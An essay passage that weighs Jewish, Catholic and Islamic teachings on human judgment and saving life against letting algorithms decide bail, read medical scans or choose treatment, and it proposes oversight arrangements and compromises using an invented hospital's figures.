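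Mercy in this sense has a clearer place after conviction. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges have to balance retribution and mercy. A defendant at a bail hearing has not been convicted of the new charge, so the judge has no guilt to forgive on that charge. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only facts relevant to the risk of misconduct, so a judge who freed a dangerous man out of compassion would have broken the rules. The Vatican's objection is therefore a stronger argument against letting algorithms set sentences or refuse parole than against using them in bail hearings.

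### What unaided judges do with their freedom

Critics reply that judges without an algorithm also predict, and do it less consistently. The economist Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues identify a key problem: judges respond to noise as if it were signal. When the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city jailed low-risk people because a stranger had been arrested for violence, they paid little attention to what was unique about each defendant.

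Judges also have personal reasons to be severe. The public may blame a judge for releasing a defendant who then kills someone, but it is unlikely to learn about a harmless defendant kept in jail. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examined bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the risk such decisions posed to the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Some judges may therefore be capable of mercy but afraid to show it, and an algorithm's recommendation may make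 leniency safer for them.

The critics' other reply is that mercy toward a defendant can harm someone else. A judge may forgive a debt owed to the court, but cannot consent to an assault on behalf of a future victim. The rabbis' duty to rescue covers a person under attack by bandits, and a judge who knows that one released defendant in five will hurt somebody cannot ignore the victims because nobody can identify them yet. This reply is convincing against a judge who frees a very dangerous man on a feeling. It is weaker for the ordinary defendant, because he is unlikely to hurt anyone and jail also harms people.

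Religious traditions have often given great weight to innocent people whom a court might harm. Maimonides wrote that it is better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to put one innocent person to death. He was discussing executions, and three months in jail is a much smaller wrong, but a believer who shares his instinct will choose a high value of *w*. A high *w* favors the judge in Wisconsin, but in Utah it favors giving judges the algorithm, and perhaps having them rely on it more than they did.

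Utah also shows that a judge can decide without meeting the defendant. Its judges made the first decision about release from a file on a screen, with no hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up, but heard nothing from the defendant or a lawyer. A judge in that position has little chance to notice remorse, so if mercy is the reason for requiring a judge, the defendant needs a hearing as well.

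A court could also let a recommendation of release take effect automatically, unless a prosecutor or a threatened victim asked for a hearing, but require a judge to meet anyone it proposed to hold. No algorithm could then jail anybody, which would address most of what the Vatican and Leo fear. In Utah, judges working alone set bail for about four in five of the people whom the PSA would have released, so the change would have freed many defendants. It would also have released some dangerous people whom a judge might have detained, and a county that adopted it would need to count them.

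## May a rule of human judgment give way to save life?

Suppose a large trial found that a program reading head scans on its own led to fewer deaths than the same program with a doctor who had to approve each reading, and other researchers confirmed the result. Authorities that require a human decision could no longer reply that the evidence for this task was thin. Whether they could relax the requirement would depend on what kind of rule it was.

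### Absolute, presumptive or prudential

The requirement for human judgment might be a rule without exceptions, or a strong presumption that gives way only for a grave reason such as saving life. The Declaration of Montreal seems to contain a presumption, since it calls for a human decision if time and circumstance permit. The requirement might also be a precaution with today's machines, which lapses for any task that a later machine does more safely alone.

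A prudential rule doesn't conflict with saving life, because anyone who holds it can follow the evidence. Weiner, who thinks it generally wise to keep humans in the loop, may have such a rule in mind. The Vatican's rule is harder to read this way. No. 32 of *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like a remark about present machines. But a footnote adds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". No. 39 also bases responsibility on moral agency, which greater accuracy doesn't provide.

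The words "always" and "never" in no. 74 suggest that its rule on treatment decisions has no exceptions. But no. 110 calls for evaluating individual applications of AI in particular contexts and responding as the effects become clearer, which is how one would apply a presumption. A defender of the strict rule can answer that a general invitation to weigh each case does not cancel a specific ban. On wording alone, the defender has the stronger argument for treatment, but not for diagnosis, which no. 74 doesn't mention.

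A rule requiring human judgment can still matter if it is read as a presumption that may give way to save life. The Sabbath is still binding even though there is a duty to break it to save a life. A believer who thinks the rule of human judgment should never give way has to show that it is one of the few rules people must keep even when doing so means losing a life.

### What Jews must die rather than do

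The Talmud lists three kinds of commandments that do not give way even to save life (Sanhedrin 74a). Hadran's *Sanhedrin 74*, a page from an organization that promotes Talmud study by women, translates the passage. In it, rabbis in Lod vote that a Jew who is told to break a commandment or die should break it, unless the commandment forbids idolatry, certain sexual relations or bloodshed.

The list also applies to illness. In a passage from Sefaria's *Top Talmud Passages Everyone Should Know*, a pregnant woman craves pork or consecrated meat. People first give her a little of the juice, then the gravy, and the forbidden food itself only if neither settles her, because saving life overrides every prohibition except the three on the list.

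In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foundations of the Torah*, Maimonides tells a Jew threatened with death to break a commandment rather than die, since God gave the commandments for people to live by. The exceptions are idolatry, forbidden sexual relations and murder. OU Torah's *Kiddush Hashem* explains that, for Maimonides, someone who chooses to die when none of these exceptions applies is responsible for his own death. So if Jewish law did contain a rule that a human must make each medical decision, the rule would have to yield to save life unless breaking it amounted to one of the three exceptions.

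Forbidden sexual relations are irrelevant here, which leaves bloodshed and idolatry. The Talmud explains the rule on bloodshed with a story about a man whose local lord ordered him to kill someone or be killed. The sage Rabba told him to let himself be killed, asking, "Who is to say that your blood is redder than his?" Rabba was condemning the killing of one person to save another. A hospital that lets a program read scans kills nobody, although some patients will die because the program missed their illness, just as some now die because a doctor did.

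In times of religious persecution, Jews must die rather than give up even a minor custom, such as how they wear their sandal straps. A religious hospital might appeal to this duty if a government forced it to use AI. But the sage Rava held that the duty does not apply when those giving the order are seeking their own benefit and not attacking the religion. By his reasoning, it would not apply when a ministry requires AI in order to save lives, or even money, because the ministry is not trying to suppress the faith.

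### Ben Dama and the charge of idolatry

One Talmudic story is more awkward for critics because it is about medicine. In Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 27*, a snake bites Ben Dama, and Jacob of Kefar Sekhanya, a disciple of Jesus, comes to heal him. Ben Dama's uncle, Rabbi Ishmael, forbids it. Ben Dama says he can cite a verse that permits the treatment, but he dies before he finishes speaking. Rabbi Ishmael calls him fortunate to have died in purity, without disobeying his colleagues.

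The Talmud identifies the verse Ben Dama had in mind as the one about living by the commandments. It explains that the verse didn't help him because heresy is enticing, and a patient who accepts a heretic's cure may be drawn into the heretic's beliefs. The danger was the healer's influence, so a better success rate would not have changed Rabbi Ishmael's mind. If AI posed the same danger, this case would be a strong precedent for refusing a program that saves lives.

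Most of the surrounding discussion is instead about safety. The rabbis feared that a gentile doctor might kill a Jewish patient, so they forbade the treatment when the patient might recover without it. They allowed it when the patient would certainly die otherwise, because a chance of full recovery was worth more than a little extra time. They also let Jews follow a gentile's advice about drugs, reasoning that nobody would risk his reputation by giving bad advice. Good evidence can change such judgments about safety. According to dafyomi.co.il, a site for students of the Talmud, Rabbi Abbahu even accepted a cure from Jacob, who used a potion that did not depend on idolatry.

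The Vatican's fear is much like Rabbi Ishmael's. No. 105 defines idolatry as substituting an artifact for God and warns that AI may be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because it at least seems to speak. People risk creating a substitute for God, it warns, if they turn to AI as a greater "Other" with which to share existence and responsibilities. Sharing responsibilities with AI could describe what a hospital does when it delegates decisions to it.

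But the warning is about people who look to AI for meaning or fulfillment, such as a man who asks a chatbot why his child died and takes the answer as revelation. It doesn't apply to a radiologist who relies on a scan reader as she relies on a blood test. A hospital would come closer to idolatry if it taught its staff that nobody may question the program.

The Vatican does not call medical delegation idolatry, even in the paragraph that forbids delegating treatment. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy permits AI on conditions, which it could hardly do if using AI were idolatry. Jachter and Abraham discuss driverless cars at length without raising the question of idolatry. A believer who wants to count delegation among the three prohibitions would therefore need a new ruling and a reason to regard trust in a program's accuracy as worship.

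### The city and the one

Maimonides' rule about a threatened city is the clearest case in which the number of lives at stake does not matter. In Commentary's *The Laws of Martyrdom*, he rules that if gentiles threaten to kill a group of Jews unless it hands over one member to be killed, the whole group must die rather than surrender anyone. If the enemy names a man who already deserves death, as Sheva ben Bichri did for rebelling against King David, the group may hand him over, but nobody should advise it to.

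Jachter explains that Karo noticed a difficulty in the rule. If killing is wrong because nobody knows whose blood is redder, the blood of a whole city should outweigh that of one person. Karo answered that the rule came down by tradition and the remark about blood only explains it, so the rule holds even where the explanation fails. A Catholic could defend no. 74 in the same way, arguing that the ban holds even in the clinic where its reasons seem weakest, because its authority doesn't depend on them. But that defense needs a tradition as old and as definite as Karo's, which a note from 2025 lacks.

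Abraham finds it intolerable that everyone should die, including the one person the refusal was meant to protect. He points out that Maimonides put the rule among the laws on sanctifying God's name, separate from those on murder and rescue, and concludes that the rule forbids a community from giving in to terror. He would therefore let surgeons separate conjoined twins if both would otherwise die. Abraham says all the authorities forbid this, but Jachter reports that Moshe Feinstein permitted it in one case.

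Islamic law has a similar limit. Al-Ghazali held that people in a sinking boat may not throw one passenger overboard to save the rest, even if they draw lots.

Whether or not Abraham is right about Maimonides, both cases involve giving up a particular person to death. A hospital that delegates diagnosis to a program doesn't do this, because it doesn't choose which patients' illnesses the program will miss and would save those patients if it knew who they were.

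### Double effect

Christians also have a text against doing wrong to achieve a good result. In Romans 3:8, Paul rejects as slander the report that Christians say, "Let us do evil that good may come." Catholic moralists take this to mean that some acts are wrong in themselves, whatever they achieve. *Veritatis Splendor*, John Paul II's 1993 encyclical, gives examples that include genocide, torture and slavery, but not leaving a decision to a machine.

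No. 74 bases its ban on what health professionals owe their patients, and duties of that kind usually have exceptions. For example, a doctor ought to examine a patient in person, but she may give instructions by radio to a ship at sea. So even if the list was never complete, as a defender can say, little besides two emphatic words supports reading the ban as exceptionless.

Even an act that is not wrong in itself may lead to deaths, and Catholics use the principle of double effect to judge such acts. It grew out of Aquinas's discussion of self-defense, in which a man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is outside his intention. In its usual modern form, a person may do something that has a good effect and a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold:

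1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

A standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life. The doctor may not kill the patient to end the pain, because then the death would be the means of ending it.

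In the invented hospital, for every 10,000 patients who go through the required review, 60 die because a doctor overturned the program's correct call. If the hospital dropped the review, 20 different patients would die because no doctor would correct the program's mistakes. The table applies the four conditions to each policy.

| Condition | Requiring review | Delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Act not wrong in itself | Met | Disputed |
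| Deaths not intended | Met | Met |
| Deaths not a means | Met | Met |
| Reason grave enough | Disputed | Met, unless the loss of a human decision outweighs 40 lives |

Neither policy depends on the deaths to achieve its purpose. The 60 deaths don't make doctors more accountable, and the 20 don't help the program find other people's illnesses. But if a hospital let a program withhold treatment from some patients so that their deaths would free beds for others, that policy would fail the third condition however many lives it saved.

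The principle therefore doesn't justify human review merely because nobody intends the resulting deaths. The hospital needs a reason grave enough to accept a net loss of 40 lives, just as the *Catechism* requires proportionate reasons for exposing people to danger. Moralists commonly add that there must be no way to achieve the same good with less harm. If someone can be answerable for the program without approving every result, the need for accountability cannot justify those deaths.

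### Deflecting the arrow

The Chazon Ish considers a bystander who can deflect an arrow from many people, but it will then kill one person who had been safe. He compares this with handing someone over to a besieging enemy to save others. One person dies and many live in both cases, but he thought that only deflecting the arrow might be permissible. As Abraham translates the passage, handing someone over is "a cruel act of murder" that merely happens to save others, whereas deflecting the arrow is in essence a rescue. Sefaria's *What would Waymo do?*, a study sheet on driverless cars, presents the two cases together.

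The question may have arisen from a real case. Jachter cites a report that a taxi driver in Haifa, whose brakes had failed on a hill, steered away from a group and killed one person, then asked the Chazon Ish whether he had done right. The Chazon Ish did not decide the matter. Waldenberg later ruled that a bystander must stay passive, because nobody may kill with his own hands, even to save many people.

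Another Israeli authority, Shaul Yisraeli, had to apply that view in the early 1980s, after a building used by Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. A small group was alive on the upper floors and a larger one on the lower floors. Rescuers could reach the larger group in time only by destroying the upper floors, which would have killed the people there. Yisraeli forbade this, and the rescuers saved the small group but did not reach the others in time.

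This view is strict, but it does not forbid delegating diagnosis. Jachter says that a doctor who can help only one of two groups should certainly save ten people on one street before two on another. The number of lives saved is a reason to choose one rescue over another, but not to kill someone to make a rescue possible. The program would fail to rescue 20 patients who were already ill, just as the doctor fails to rescue the 60. It would not cause their illness, whereas the bystander redirects the arrow at a new victim.

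Driverless cars are a harder case, because one may hit a pedestrian whom a human driver would have avoided. Similarly, a false alarm may lead to dangerous surgery on a healthy patient. Both can harm people who would otherwise have been unharmed. But when a city allows driverless cars, nobody directs one at a particular person, and each pedestrian's risk goes down.

For this situation, Jachter cites the 19th-century commentary *Tiferet Yisrael*, which permitted inoculation against smallpox even though, by its estimate, about one person in a thousand caught the disease from it, because going without was much more dangerous. Yona Reiss, an American rabbinic judge, applies the ruling to self-driving cars. Someone who chose inoculation accepted the risk for himself, whereas a pedestrian has no say, so the precedent fits patients better than pedestrians. Reiss still extends it to self-driving cars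 because the community as a whole is so much safer with them.

Reiss's view is especially useful because he is strict about harm that a person sets in motion in advance. J. David Bleich, an American authority on Jewish medical law, forbids a driver to swerve into one person to save five but would let a programmer write that instruction in advance. He compares the programmer to a farmer, who may build a barrier before a flood even if the water then runs onto a neighbor's land. In Jachter's account, Yosef Sprung and his colleagues at an Israeli institute add that the programmer is protecting a "statistical man" and never judges between actual people. Reiss disagrees. He argues that if a farmer may not divert water that has already reached his field, he may not install a device to divert it for him, and that programmers likewise may not build a car to do what its driver may not. Reiss can therefore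 reject an instruction to sacrifice someone and still accept a car that sometimes makes fatal mistakes.

When a scan reader misses a bleed, it has failed at what it was built to do, and its makers will try to prevent the next miss. This differs from a car that swerves into a bystander because it was programmed to, since the car is working as planned.

The distinction is harder to rely on once people know which patients the errors will affect. If the gaps in health data that worry Daly make a program less accurate than doctors for Black women, a hospital that delegates every reading to it still intends nobody's death. But the hospital is lowering the risk for most patients by raising it for a group it can identify, so it ought to keep the doctor's review for that group.

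### Responsibility without a decision in each case

A presumption in favor of human decision should give way if the evidence shows that it leads to more deaths and if other means can serve its purpose. Much of that purpose is to keep people responsible for decisions. The Vatican asks in no. 44 of *Antiqua et Nova* that ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI rest with human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage. No. 111 quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine.

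People can delegate a task and remain responsible for it. Before a hospital lets a program act alone, staff can test it on the hospital's own patients. A named director can authorize the program for a stated task and withdraw permission if it does badly. Others can monitor the results and hear appeals from patients, and the hospital or the manufacturer can compensate anyone the program harms. People make all these decisions, even when the program alone determines whether a particular patient has a bleed.

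Monitoring can reveal failures that a doctor who reviews cases one at a time would miss. Suppose that each month the hospital checks the program's readings for 200 patients who turned out to be seriously ill. At its usual miss rate of 8 percent, the program should have missed about 16 of them. If a new scanner raises the miss rate to 12 percent, the expected number is 24. If the miss rate had not changed, 24 or more misses would occur in only about 3 percent of months, so the director would have good reason to investigate at once. A radiologist who reads a few of these scans a week would probably not notice the change.

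Appeals are less useful in medicine than in court. A defendant whom an algorithm would jail knows it and can ask for a judge, but a patient whose bleed the program missed goes home believing she is well and has no reason to appeal. A hospital that relied mainly on appeals would protect only patients who suspect a mistake. It has to look for missed cases itself by following up patients whom the program cleared.

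This kind of oversight satisfies most of no. 44, but it does not replace everything a doctor provides when making the decision personally. No. 47 describes responsibility as care for others, which is "more than simply accounting for results achieved", and a director with excellent figures has only accounted for results. For a task such as reading a scan, another person can provide that care by sitting down with the patient afterward.

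### Four compromises

Hospitals can keep some human decisions while giving up others. The table shows how many of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients would die under each arrangement, compared with 120 under the present review and 80 if the program's diagnoses always stood. The middle two figures depend on assumptions explained below.

| Arrangement | Deaths | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
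| Program diagnoses, doctor decides treatment | 80 | The doctor's corrections of the diagnosis |
| Doctor must consult the program and justify each override | 92 | Time, and some correct overrides |
| Patient chooses program alone or with review | 100 | Equal protection for all patients |
| Program acts alone only where no clinician is available | 120 | Any benefit to patients who have a doctor |

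The first arrangement saves the most lives here, as long as doctors act on the diagnosis. A doctor who distrusts it could still refuse to treat, which would have the same effect as wrongly overriding it. The hospital could ask her to handle the program's finding like a laboratory result. She could order a repeat if she suspected a mix-up, or withhold a drug because of the patient's other illnesses or fears, but not merely because she saw no clot herself.

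This arrangement complies with the wording of no. 74, but Pegoraro and Ars could not accept it, because they want diagnosis to remain part of the physician's reasoning. The arrangement meets Ghaly's conditions, since a competent physician still treats the patient with the patient's consent. It is also a reasonable way to obey Karo's rule in Jewish law that a lesser expert should give way to a greater one, if the rule covers programs at all.

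Mandatory consultation is the easiest compromise for religious authorities to accept. A doctor still makes every decision, as no. 74 and the Catholic statement on medicine require. She must take the program's warning seriously, as the Yom Kippur rule for disagreeing doctors suggests, and use the available tools competently, as Ghaly asks. The figure of 92 deaths assumes that having to give reasons prevents half of the 600 wrong overrides and a tenth of the 200 right ones. Nobody knows whether the requirement would work that well. The doctor described by Toro-Tobon and colleagues had to write a justification before she could reject a false cancer warning, which gave her an incentive to accept it. A hospital could reduce that bias by sometimes also asking doctors for reasons when they agree with the program.

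Patient choice would save 20 lives if half the patients chose the program alone. Weiss's view that others must help patients get the better care they choose supports this approach, as does the Islamic requirement of consent. No. 74 probably rules it out for treatment, though a Catholic hospital could offer the choice for diagnosis. But an unconscious stroke patient can't choose, and a poor patient who can afford only the program has little choice. The approach also doesn't suit driving, because a passenger's choice of car affects pedestrians too.

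The last arrangement doesn't help this hospital, because it has doctors. It helps in places like the earlier example with too few radiologists, where insisting on review left 712 of 1,000 seriously ill patients undiagnosed and using the program alone left 80. If radiologists reviewed the 300 scans they had time for and the program read the other 700 alone, they would miss 12 and 56 patients respectively, or 68 in all. Where review improves the results, this mixed policy is better than applying either rule to everyone.

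The view that the rule is a presumption, which may give way to save life, has the best precedents. Leviticus 19:16 condemns standing by when a life is in danger, and the rabbis who distrusted gentile doctors let a dying patient use one when there was no other hope. The Islamic resolution of 1992 makes treatment obligatory when going without it may lead to death. The Vatican welcomes AI that brings care to isolated people, but no. 74 of Antiqua et Nova reserves treatment decisions for humans. The Vatican would have to read that rule as a presumption before a program could also choose the drug. If the rule had no exceptions, a patient could die even though a program had identified both the illness and the cure.

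If the rule may give way when no doctor is available, much would depend on what counts as "available". A radiologist who can read a scan tomorrow is not available to someone with a bleed in the brain. A health ministry should set the longest acceptable wait for each condition and keep training doctors, or the exception will become an excuse for not hiring them.
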